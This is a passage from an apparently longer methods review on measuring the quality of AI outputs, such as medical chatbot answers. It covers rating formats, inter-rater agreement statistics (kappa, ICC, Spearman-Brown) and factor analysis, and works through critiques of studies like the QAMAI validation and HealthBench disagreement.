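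Seeing two translations side by side mainly helped translators mark errors more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same mistake, translators marked it consistently 27 per cent of the time in separate texts and 68 per cent side by side. The three formats ranked nine of the ten pairs of systems in the same order. In the tenth, simple preference reversed the order given by both kinds of error marking, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Song and colleagues had collected the single-text markings a year earlier for another purpose, so the translators' extra experience may explain part of the improvement in consistency.

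An earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), found a much sharper conflict between ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same chatbot answers. The two formats disagreed on 58 per cent of 500 comparisons. That count includes pairs in which one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were less common. People seemed to give higher ratings to denser answers but prefer the more accurate answer when they saw two together.

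The format even affected which system looked better. The researchers used pairwise choices to improve one version of a model and ratings to improve another. When people judged by pairwise choice, the first version's win rate was 11.2 points above the original model's and the second's was 5.3 points above. When they judged by rating, the first version led the original by 4 points and the second by 5.

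A preference also doesn't show why the rater holds it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues asked five experts to rank AI-written research reports on computer science. The experts agreed on only 55 per cent of pairs. Hwang and colleagues state that agreement rises to 82.9 per cent if pairs that only one expert called a tie get half credit. Half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5 per cent, so the 82.9 per cent figure seems to give those pairs full credit. If so, they account for about 28 of the 45 percentage points of disagreement.

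In a later round, the experts also scored each report's relevance, coverage and citations. One expert's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed relevance and how well the citations supported the claims, so "better" was a somewhat different construct for each of them. Hwang and colleagues recommend using preferences to compare whole systems and separate judgements to check particular qualities.

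That advice fits the results of *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), in which factual errors and inconsistency affected people's overall scores much less than refusals did. But asking about errors separately did not isolate them completely. Raters also reported more factual errors when a reply had been taken from a different prompt, although the mismatch does not make its statements any less true. This looks like the halo effect that probably affected the CLEAR pilot.

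### Google's yes/no questions for health answers

Narrower questions might reduce the influence of a rater's overall impression. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) describe a Google study that tested this on answers about metabolic health, including diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. The researchers broke criteria that used rating scales or open text into a much larger set of yes/no questions, which they named Precise Boolean rubrics. For example, an item on how well an answer uses the patient's data might become one question about blood sugar, another about cholesterol, and so on.

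The full set of criteria took people too long to complete, so the researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, read the patient's question, the answer and each criterion, and remove the criteria that did not apply. They called the shortened version an Adaptive Precise Boolean rubric. Gemini's decisions had an average accuracy of 0.77 when judged against the majority view of three medical experts who classified the criteria by hand.

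Both experts and non-experts used the rubrics. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was significantly higher with the yes/no questions than with Likert scales. The adaptive version kept this advantage and took less than half as long as the full set and about half as long as the Likert form. Filtering by Gemini improved agreement as much as filtering by the medical experts.

The researchers also tested whether the scores respond to changes in answer quality. They gave the model increasing amounts of a person's health data, expecting better answers. The yes/no scores rose with the amount of data, but the Likert averages changed little, especially when a model grader did the scoring. In another test, they used real data from 141 people with metabolic conditions. For each person, they generated one answer from the complete data and another from a prompt that left out key biomarkers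 and told the model not to use personal data. The yes/no scores consistently showed a large drop in quality, while the Likert scores showed a smaller and less consistent one.

This is good evidence that the new form is quicker and easier to agree on, but weaker evidence that yes/no answers were the cause, because the researchers also changed the number and content of the questions. Averaging many answers cancels some random error, whatever their format. A model grader gave all the scores in the test with 141 people, so the results do not show that doctors with a rating scale would have missed the difference.

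The tests also varied only one aspect of quality, the use of personal data. An answer could quote a patient's blood sugar, weight and cholesterol correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose. Raters using the yes/no form would catch this only if the form had a question about the dose and Gemini did not remove it. The hospital cannot tell from an accuracy of 0.77 how often the filter removes an important question. Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer distinctions of a Likert scale are sometimes useful.

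The creativity tests showed that a yes/no format doesn't guarantee agreement either. Raters can find a blood sugar value in a text, but deciding whether a story's ending feels "earned" requires interpretation.

### A rubric for every case

Google's method selects questions from one long list. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), Shah, Hines and colleagues went further and had clinicians write new criteria for every case. They evaluated Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical tool that turns recorded conversations between doctors and patients into chart entries. Twenty clinicians wrote the study's 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits and 87 were synthetic.

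For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote criteria and gave each a weight. An AI scoring agent later judged how far a note met each criterion, from 0 to 1, and calculated

score = 100 × (sum of weight × satisfaction) / (sum of weights)

To validate a rubric, the researchers had the agent score the best and worst notes three times each. They accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. With the accepted rubrics, the best note outscored the worst by a median of 82.9 points and a mean of 68.5. The middle half of the gaps ran from 43 to 96 points.

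These gaps are large partly because of how the researchers chose the rubrics. Of the clinicians' 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed the test, so the median excludes those that failed to separate the notes. The clinicians had also read both notes before writing the rubrics. If the best note recorded a change of dose and the worst did not, a single heavily weighted criterion about the dose could produce a wide gap. Passing the test shows that the agent can reproduce the clinician's choice between two notes, but not that the rubric covers everything a good note on that visit needs.

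Comparing how two clinicians' rubrics rank the same ten notes is more informative. Shah and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of Hyperscribe and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rubrics put three out of four pairs of notes in the same order. The choice of clinician therefore affected the ranking a good deal, even though each rubric had passed its own test.

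Agreement later fell, probably because the notes had improved. The median score rose from about 84 to 95 per cent, and at least a quarter of scores in the last three versions were perfect. A rubric cannot rank notes that meet all its criteria. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference" between the best and worst notes.

The scoring rule also uses only positive weights, and every criterion describes something to reward, so a note that invents a diagnosis loses no points unless some criterion rewards leaving such things out. The rules required each rubric to cover completeness and discourage repetition, but clinicians' rubrics had from 1 to 15 criteria, so at least one apparently combined or omitted these requirements. Canvas Medical funded the work and employed or contracted several of the researchers. Nobody has yet shown that the method works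 as well for another company's product.

### When two answers are both defensible

Sometimes an expert can defend more than one answer to an item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. If a form allows only one answer, raters have to pick among the defensible ones, and they do this in different ways.

Suppose a panel of emergency doctors and a panel of family doctors each classify the same 100 replies as safe or unsafe. Both panels believe that 20 replies are clearly unsafe, 60 are clearly safe, and 20 could reasonably go either way. The emergency doctors call the doubtful ones unsafe and the family doctors call them safe, so the panels report 40 and 20 unsafe replies. If each panel had judged a different chatbot with this same mix of replies, a hospital comparing them would have concluded that one was twice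 as dangerous as the other. The difference is what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, and it arises because the form gives the panels no way to mark a reply as doubtful.

The remedy is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a *response set*. Both panels would then mark 20 replies as unsafe, 60 as safe and 20 as both. Researchers can't recover response sets from single answers afterwards, because many different sets could have produced the same answers. Response sets also distinguish doubt from disagreement. One doctor in the hospital's pilot was confident that a week's rest was safe for the swollen calf, so he would mark only one answer, while an undecided doctor would mark two.

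Guerdan and colleagues studied how this affects the choice of a model grader. Across 11 rating tasks, they estimated how often a grader that had given the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this ranged from 10 to 53 per cent, depending on the model. The human raters in these datasets had given only single answers, so the researchers simulated a range of possibilities for which other answers they would have accepted. When people and models resolved doubtful cases differently, the grader that best matched people's single answers could perform about 30 per cent worse than one picked with response sets. The size of that loss depends on the simulation, but the hospital's two panels would have the same problem even without an AI grader.

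The simplest fix is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or, for comparisons, "tie". A vague "maybe" would also attract raters who are tired or have not read the reply carefully. Where no clear definition is possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend response sets, though these may demand more thought from raters. A team that already has single answers can collect both single answers and response sets for a small sample, then use them to correct the rest. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, a sample of 100 items worked almost as well as full information.

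### Agreement or coverage

People who examine trainee doctors have long had to choose between checklists and overall ratings. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* describes the usual trade-off. Checklists make scoring more objective but often miss the cause of a poor performance, such as a gap in reasoning. Overall ratings cover the whole performance but are more open to bias.

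Case-specific rubrics may not even improve agreement between raters. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the case-specific checklist had poor reliability and correlated only 0.19 with a rating of overall performance. A nine-item scale of general competencies correlated 0.85 with the same rating, although a halo effect could explain some of that correlation. Checklists have done better in other clinical exams, so a team has to test its own.

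Case-specific criteria fit each output better than a general form, but each rubric then needs its own content validity check. With a median of five criteria each, the 1,646 clinical rubrics contain roughly 8,000 items. A panel of three would have to make about 25,000 relevance ratings to calculate a content validity index for all of them.

Having the panel review a template once takes less work. The hospital's template could require every rubric to cover harm from following the reply, missing warnings and false reassurance, and to penalize dangerous advice. Clinicians would write the criteria for each patient's message before seeing any replies, and a second clinician would check a random sample of rubrics for gaps. Raters could also give each reply an overall safety rating with a reason. When a reply scores well on its rubric but gets a low safety rating, the rater's reason may point to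 a missing criterion.

The choice of format also depends on the decision the scores will inform. Pairwise preferences may be enough if the hospital has already decided to buy one of two chatbots. But if it is deciding whether patients should use a chatbot at all, it needs a format that can show that both are unsafe.

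## What agreement and correlation among ratings can show

After the main study, researchers usually calculate two kinds of statistics from the ratings. Agreement between raters shows how far a score depends on who gave it. Correlations between items show whether the items rise and fall together, as they should if they measure one construct. Validation studies rely heavily on both because they require no data beyond the ratings and so take little extra work. But because they use only the ratings, neither can reveal a mistake that all the raters share.

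### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

Percentage agreement is misleading when most outputs fall into one category. Suppose two clinicians each sort the same 100 replies into 90 safe and 10 unsafe. They agree on 82 safe replies and two unsafe ones, so they give the same answer 84 per cent of the time. But two people who called 90 per cent of replies safe at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

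kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11. That seems fair, since the clinicians disagree about 16 of the 18 replies that at least one of them called unsafe. For numbered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Kappa compares two raters, while *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares observed with expected disagreement, works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings.

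The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. Let s be the variance between outputs, r the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and e the remaining variance, including raters' disagreements about particular outputs. The ICC for one rater is s/(s + r + e). For the average of k raters it is s/(s + (r + e)/k), because averaging reduces the effect of r and e. If only the ranking of outputs matters and every rater scores every output, researchers can leave out r, since a rater who takes a point off every output does not change their order. This gives a *consistency* ICC, whereas the version with r measures *agreement*.

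The choice of ICC makes a large difference. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, gives variances of 0.871, 0.145 and 0.391 for human raters who scored language learners' written requests. These three variances yield four ICCs.

| | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.87 |

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) asks researchers to state which form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) they used. It suggests calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, and applying these labels to the confidence interval as well as the estimate. It also warns that a low ICC may only mean that the outputs were very similar. The right form depends on how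 people will use the instrument. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2024) explains that a team that will rely on one rater per output needs the single-rater ICC, even if several people took part in the reliability study.

### From an average back to one rater

Readers can recover the single-rater figure from a published average. Combine all the error variance and scale the total to 1, so that one rater's reliability r1 is the variance between outputs and 1 − r1 is the error. Averaging k raters divides the error by k:

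rk = r1 / (r1 + (1 − r1)/k) = k·r1 / (1 + (k − 1)·r1)

This is the *Spearman-Brown formula*. Multiplying out gives rk + (k − 1)·r1·rk = k·r1, and collecting the terms in r1 gives

r1 = rk / (k − (k − 1)·rk)

A study of chatbot answers about back surgery, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, reports ICCs for both a single rater and the average of its three raters, so the formula can be checked against its results. For quality, the average had an ICC of 0.768. The formula gives 0.768/(3 − 2 × 0.768) = 0.52 for one rater, which matches the published 0.524. For patient safety, the ICC was 0.494 for the average and 0.246 for a single rater.

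The formula assumes that extra raters would resemble the existing ones and make unrelated errors. It held up fairly well outside medicine in *Better Together* (2019), where raters used a rubric to judge intelligence reports. The average ICC rose from 0.498 for two raters to 0.897 for 15. Applying the formula backwards to these figures gives similar values for a single rater, 0.33 and 0.37. A good ICC such as 0.9 can therefore come from raters whose individual ratings agree rather poorly.

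Comparing a model grader with an average of human ratings can also make the grader look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 on one of three qualities. Two model graders scored at least 0.63 on the same quality against the experts' average. The researchers caution that this does not mean the models did better than the experts, because averaging removed some of each expert's individual variation from the standard.

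### QAMAI's 0.983

QAMAI, a six-item form for rating medical answers, has the most striking reliability figure of any expert instrument of this kind. *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2024) describes how eight people, including two surgeons, an AI engineer and a patient representative, adapted the form from a modified DISCERN. Five researchers tested the draft on answers from ChatGPT-4. In the main study, 27 head and neck surgeons scored 30 ChatGPT-4 answers to patients' questions, theoretical questions and clinical cases. They rated accuracy, clarity, relevance, completeness, sources and usefulness from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30. Eighteen assessments were missing, which left 792. The five testers came from the working group that ran the study, so some of the 27 surgeons may already have known the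 form.

Vaira and colleagues report an average ICC of 0.983 and call the reliability excellent. The figure describes the average of all the surgeons. With 27 raters, the formula gives

r1 = 0.983 / (27 − 26 × 0.983) = 0.983 / 1.442 = 0.68

The published confidence interval, 0.973 to 0.991, converts to 0.57 to 0.80 for one surgeon, which is moderate to good by Koo and Li's labels.

The number of raters is somewhat uncertain. The paper reports the accompanying test as F(29, 542) = 68.3. The 29 is the number of answers minus one, and the 542 would normally equal (30 − 1) × (k − 1), where k is the number of raters. Solving for k gives 19.7, which suggests that the analysis included only 19 or 20 surgeons, perhaps because the software dropped those with missing ratings. The reliability of one surgeon's ratings would then be about 0.74 or 0.75.

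However, no whole number of raters gives exactly 542, and some software calculates the second number differently for agreement ICCs. The manual page for the R function *icc* shows 39.7 in an example where the usual formula gives 38. The manual of a competing function, *icc corr*, describes this as an error. The code in *R/iccbot.R* reproduces the *icc* calculation. For QAMAI with all 27 surgeons, it gives a number between about 440 and 570, depending on the digits lost in rounding 0.983. So 542 is also compatible with 27 raters, and the best estimate for one surgeon is between 0.68 and 0.75.

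Few later users will have 27 surgeons to rate answers. *Enhancing patient-centered information on implant dentistry through prompt engineering* had two periodontists apply the form, and *Can artificial intelligence manage malnutrition?* had three geriatricians. If one rater's reliability is 0.68, two raters together would reach 0.81 and three would reach 0.87, provided that the new raters and answers resemble the original ones. The geriatricians reported 0.84, which is decent but shows why each new study has to measure its own reliability rather than rely on the 0.983 from the 27 surgeons.

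### One factor, six items

Researchers examine a form's internal structure with *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables, or *factors*, that could explain the correlations between items. In a model with one factor, each standardised item score is

item = loading × factor + a part unique to the item

The square of an item's *loading* is the share of its variance that the factor explains, and the model predicts that any two items correlate by the product of their loadings. For QAMAI, the loadings were 0.856 for usefulness, 0.772 for relevance, 0.743 for accuracy, 0.719 for completeness, 0.681 for clarity and 0.449 for sources. Usefulness and accuracy should therefore correlate at about 0.64, but clarity and sources at only about 0.31. The squares of the six loadings average 0.511, so Vaira and colleagues report that the single factor explains 51.1 per cent of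 the variance, which leaves almost half unexplained.

These figures come from an *exploratory* analysis, which estimates the number of factors from the data. Vaira and colleagues then ran a *confirmatory* analysis, which tests a model that the researchers have specified. One index of fit, the CFI, was 0.989, well above their minimum of 0.95. The other, the RMSEA, was 0.053, just over their limit of 0.05, though they still describe the fit as good. This near miss matters little. The bigger problem is that they appear to have run both analyses on the same ratings. Although they had expected a single dimension from the start, reusing the ratings means that the confirmatory analysis is not an independent test of the model.

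Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.837 for QAMAI, is roughly the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of raters. For six items of similar variance, 0.837 implies an average correlation of 0.837/(6 − 5 × 0.837) = 0.46. Using alpha as a measure of reliability assumes that the items all measure the same thing about equally strongly and that their errors are unrelated, but alpha does not test these assumptions. For example, a form could have three items on accuracy and three on style, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and zero between groups. The average correlation would be 0.32 and alpha would be 0.74, above the usual minimum of 0.70, although the total mixes two unrelated qualities.

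### A real quality or a halo

A single factor in QAMAI could mean that good medical answers tend to be good in most respects. An answer that misunderstands the question will be irrelevant, incomplete and useless, so scores on those items should correlate. But the same result would appear if each surgeon's overall impression of an answer influenced all six scores, a halo effect that probably occurred in the CLEAR pilot. A halo effect would also raise Cronbach's alpha, because alpha measures consistency by how strongly items correlate, and errors shared across items increase those correlations.

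Sources had by far the lowest loading, which counts against a complete halo. Vaira and colleagues found that 30.6 per cent of the references in the answers did not exist, and the surgeons apparently could mark down an answer's references without marking down everything else. Ordinary readers can easily spot a missing or odd reference list, but a smoothly written medical error may fool even a specialist, so it is harder to tell whether the surgeons also separated accuracy from clarity.

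The 792 pooled assessments cover only 30 answers and come from at most 27 people, so they are not independent observations. As with the CLEAR pilot, a mix of generous and harsh raters would make the items correlate even if all the answers were identical. Tests of fit that treat the assessments as independent will also overstate the certainty of the results.

Vaira and colleagues could separate these effects using their existing data. Averaging each item over the surgeons and correlating the 30 averages would show whether the qualities go together across answers. Subtracting those averages and correlating what remains would show how far one surgeon's strictness or impression spreads from item to item. But if fluent prose impressed all the surgeons alike, the averages would also contain that halo, which an experiment like deleting the allergy from the hospital's summary could rule out. The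 researchers could remove an essential step from an answer without making any remaining sentence false or unclear. Without a halo, ratings of completeness and usefulness should drop, while those of accuracy and clarity should stay about the same.

All 30 answers also came from one model, on one day in May 2023, in response to a prompt that asked for precision and references. If ChatGPT-4's clear answers were usually accurate, the clarity and accuracy items would correlate in this sample, but another model might write just as clearly when it was wrong. The total score could then be misleading, because an answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 on every other item gets 26 out of 30, which QAMAI classifies as "very good quality".

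### Crossing qualities with methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a stronger test, the *multitrait-multimethod* design. Investigators measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Scores for the same quality should correlate across methods, and more strongly than scores for different qualities measured by the same method.

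The hospital could have one group of clinicians rate replies for accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5, and have other clinicians judge the same two qualities with yes/no checklists. A different person should complete each checklist, so that one person's impression of a reply can't make the two checklists' results correlate. The invented correlations below show the pattern that each of three explanations would produce.

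| Correlation between | Two distinct qualities | One real overall quality | Halo in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating and accuracy checklist | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Completeness rating and completeness checklist | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy rating and completeness rating | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy rating and completeness checklist | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

A factor analysis of the ratings alone uses only the third row, where a real overall quality and a halo effect are nearly indistinguishable. The other rows separate them, because one clinician's impression cannot raise another clinician's checklist score. The design still fails if both groups respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as polished prose.

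Published studies of AI outputs rarely measure several qualities with several methods each, but some of their data show why it would be worthwhile. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 paid annotators score chatbot responses on five attributes. Helpfulness correlated at 0.943 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity, so the annotators did not simply give each response the same score on every attribute. Wang and colleagues think correctness mattered so much to helpfulness because nearly all the responses were coherent.

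Overlapping definitions may also contribute to the correlation. The later guidelines are mainly based on those from *HelpSteer* (2023), which give a response the lowest correctness score if it is false, irrelevant or does the wrong task. The last two faults would make it unhelpful by definition. There is also a hint of a halo effect. After filtering, agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness. If the 0.943 correlation comes from averages of three annotators, the comparable reliability would be about 0.92, and two scores with unrelated errors should not correlate more strongly than that. However, the margin is small, and kappa is not strictly comparable with a correlation. The annotators were also not domain experts, so the result does not show how closely helpfulness and correctness scores from doctors or lawyers would correlate.

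Experts have a similar problem, at least in psychiatry. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages on eight items. Scores for the severity of possible harm and for its likelihood correlated at 0.914, although a severe harm can be unlikely. Scores for empathy and for boundaries (how clearly the reply states the AI's limits) correlated at 0.90 for one psychiatrist, 0.40 for another and 0.05 for the third. All three read the same replies, so these differences come from the raters. The 0.05 figure needs some caution, because that psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of replies the same score for boundaries, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, pooling the three psychiatrists' scores in one factor analysis would produce a structure that fits none of them.

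### Raters, cases and runs

An ICC usually treats raters as the only source of error. But a chatbot's average score also depends on which messages the hospital chose and on which reply the chatbot happened to generate, since it can answer the same message differently each time. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach helped to develop, estimates the variance from each source separately and then predicts how precise a different design would be. Leaving out interactions, the error variance of one chatbot's average is

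cases/c + replies/(c × n) + raters/k + remainder/(c × n × k)

for c messages, n replies to each message and k raters. Suppose the variances are 0.40 between messages, 0.10 between replies to the same message, 0.09 between raters and 0.30 for the remainder.

| Design | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 messages, 1 reply each, 3 raters | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 30 messages, 10 replies each, 3 raters | 0.044 | 0.21 |
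| 300 messages, 1 reply each, 3 raters | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 30 messages, 1 reply each, 27 raters | 0.020 | 0.14 |

In this example, collecting ten times as many replies would barely improve precision, because differences in strictness among the three raters limit it. With different variances, adding messages might help most. QAMAI's design has only one reply to each question, so we can't estimate how much the scores would change if ChatGPT-4 answered again.

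The same method applies when AI models do the rating. In Kishore's simulation, when one model scored the same texts repeatedly with one prompt, its scores agreed almost perfectly (alpha was about 0.93). When Kishore also counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error, the reliability of a single score fell to 0.74. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real data. Agreement was 0.92 to 0.98 across repeated runs of one model grader, but 0.78 across four different models.

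These estimates need enough examples of each source of variance, such as models or raters. Kishore's simulation had only three models, and the 95 per cent interval for the variance between them ran from 0.02 to 4.14. Human studies can have the same problem. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) used this method to compare human and AI scoring of students' writing, but had only two human raters.

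A high coefficient does not rule out bias either. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated models. Their combined scores were highly reliable and agreed with the human raters as closely as the humans agreed with each other. The bias only appeared when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text. The generalizability analysis had counted the effect of the shared preference as real differences in quality.

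### Disagreement as noise and as information

Low agreement often leads researchers to train raters or remove unreliable ones. Wang and colleagues raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71 by clarifying difficult cases, checking annotations and keeping the three closest scores for each response. They then removed responses on which annotators still differed widely, and agreement reached 0.79. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations. This filtering may well produce better training data, but the final figure overstates how closely new annotators would agree, because the researchers selected ratings for agreement. They may also have discarded scores from careful annotators who noticed something the others missed.

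Some disagreement among raters comes from missing information, which training cannot supply. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether AI replies met given criteria. The doctors disagreed on 28 per cent of cases in which the user's message was unclear or lacked context, and on 13 per cent of cases without such uncertainty. The rate was also 13 per cent where the medicine itself was uncertain. Adding the missing details to test messages might therefore reduce disagreement, although this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in it.

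Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4 per cent of the variance in judgements to differences in doctors' strictness, 15.8 per cent to the criteria and the remaining 81.8 per cent to individual cases. They interpret this remainder as noise in the doctors' judgement. But their model has no term for the reply, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies that the doctors agreed about. Pairs of doctors disagreed 22 per cent of the time, which implies that disagreement accounts for roughly 61 per cent of the total variance. Removing the strictest doctors would eliminate hardly any of this disagreement.

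Jafari and colleagues argue that much expert disagreement is not noise. Their three psychiatrists had a 90-minute training session and detailed scoring instructions, but the ICC for a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the item. The ICC for the average of all three was still only 0.22 to 0.56. Disagreement was higher for replies about suicide than for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

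Boundaries had the lowest agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.20. In interviews, Expert C, whose scores averaged 2.1, reported giving high scores only when the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A, whose scores averaged 3.8, was satisfied if the reply did not pretend to be therapy and recommended professional help. A combined mean of about 3 would reflect neither expert's standard, and adding raters would only make that mean more precise.

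This is persuasive for boundaries but less so for the other items. The psychiatrists explained their approaches after they had finished scoring, and people can find a coherent philosophy behind inconsistent scores. Jafari and colleagues also argue that Expert C consistently saw the replies as both less adequate and more harmful. However, in one place they describe 5 as the best score on every item, and in another they describe it as the most harmful score on the harm items. If 5 was the best score throughout, Expert C's high harm scores would mean that Expert C saw the replies as less harmful.

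Asking people to score the same outputs again can help separate noise from stable differences between raters. QAMAI's surgeons rescored the answers after about ten days, and their two sets of totals correlated at 0.876. If differences between answers account for about 68 per cent of the variance in one surgeon's scores, then roughly 20 per cent comes from lasting differences between surgeons and 12 per cent from scores that change on a second reading. If the answers account for 75 per cent, the higher estimate, the share from lasting differences between surgeons is about 13 per cent. That share would look larger than it is if surgeons remembered their first scores.

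A stable difference might reflect a considered view or just a habit of giving low marks. The hospital could find out which by asking psychiatrists to score the boundaries item twice, first by Expert C's rule and then by Expert A's. If they agree under each rule, they see the same things in the replies and differ only about what a chatbot should have to tell users. The hospital can then choose a rule and write it into the item. If they still disagree, the hospital needs to look for unclear wording, missing context or careless scoring.

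## Checking ratings against evidence from outside the instrument

To catch a mistake that all its raters share, the hospital needs information from outside the form, such as a pharmacist's list of the errors in each reply.

### Five comparisons and how an instrument can fail them

| Test | What the hospital does | What would count against the form |
|---|---|---|
| Known-groups comparison | Scores replies that it already knows to differ in quality, such as correct replies and copies with a wrong dose | The bad replies score as well as the good ones |
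| Convergent evidence | Compares accuracy scores with another measure of accuracy, such as the pharmacist's error count | The two measures are barely related |
| Discriminant evidence | Compares accuracy scores with a measure of a different quality, such as politeness | Accuracy scores follow politeness about as closely as they follow the error count |
| Predicted relations | Works out from its definition how scores should respond to a change, such as giving the chatbot less of the patient's record | Completeness scores stay the same or rise |
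| Prediction of outcomes | Finds out what happens when people act on the replies | Patients who receive high-scoring replies act no more safely than other patients |

A known-groups comparison is the easiest of these checks to run and the easiest to pass. The PDSQI-9's developers ran one with good and bad summaries. Such a comparison is convincing only if the groups differ in little besides quality. If the good replies have 250 words and the bad ones 60, a form that measured only length would separate them perfectly.

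Correlations need some care too, because random error weakens them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the clinicians' scores have a reliability of 0.6 and the pharmacist's counts 0.8, even a perfect relation between what they measure would produce a correlation of only √0.48 = 0.69. An observed 0.6 would then be good convergent evidence. By the same formula, if the clinicians' scores correlated at 0.5 with a measure of politeness as reliable as the pharmacist's counts, the true correlation would be 0.72, a more serious problem for discriminant validity than the observed 0.5.

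Papers on AI evaluation sometimes call one test by the name of another. For example, *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that builds automatic metrics from a small amount of human feedback. The paper cites Campbell and Fiske and describes two of its checks as measuring "convergent-discriminant validity". *Sensitivity* is the share of outputs whose score falls after a language model deliberately makes them worse. *Stability* is one minus the average change in score after edits that should preserve quality, such as rephrasing.

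Sensitivity is a known-groups comparison, and stability is a check for construct-irrelevant variance. Both are useful, but neither involves a measure of a second construct. Suppose a grader is meant to measure accuracy but responds only to fluency. If the degraded texts are clumsy as well as wrong, their scores will fall, so the grader will pass the sensitivity check. It will also pass the stability check, because a smooth rephrasing won't change the scores. Comparing its scores with a fluency scale would reveal the problem. Stability also depends on how widely the scores spread. If every score lies between 0.7 and 0.8, stability cannot fall below 0.9, even if the grader is erratic within that range.

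### Confident wording and missed errors

The most direct way to find construct-irrelevant variance is to change something that should not matter and see whether the scores change. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and varied the complexity of the language in other versions. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked errors in 1,500 outputs. The researchers checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates.

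The table gives the share of replies marked as containing a factual error, leaving out replies in which the model refused the task.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the confident replies, where the researchers found the most. The rate of errors they reported was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious replies but less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for confident ones. Anyone who chose an instruction based on the crowdworkers' reports would have picked the one with the highest error rate in the researchers' check.

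That reversal is less certain than the crowdworkers' failure to notice errors. The researchers found errors in 6 of 48 cautious replies and 14 of 57 confident ones, too few to establish that confident replies are more prone to error. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so the instruction changed their content as well as their tone. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they checked the replies. Still, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

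There seems to be no published replication with domain experts, and the result might not hold for them. A cardiologist who knows the right dose doesn't need to judge it by the tone of the sentence, though she may rely on tone as much as anyone when a reply is about something outside her field. A replication would have to vary how confident a reply sounds without changing what it claims. "The dose may be 50 mg" is a weaker claim than "The dose is 50 mg", so a rater could reasonably treat it as a smaller error. Researchers could avoid this problem by keeping the sentence about the dose fixed and varying the confidence of the sentences around it.

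### Empathy in replies to patients

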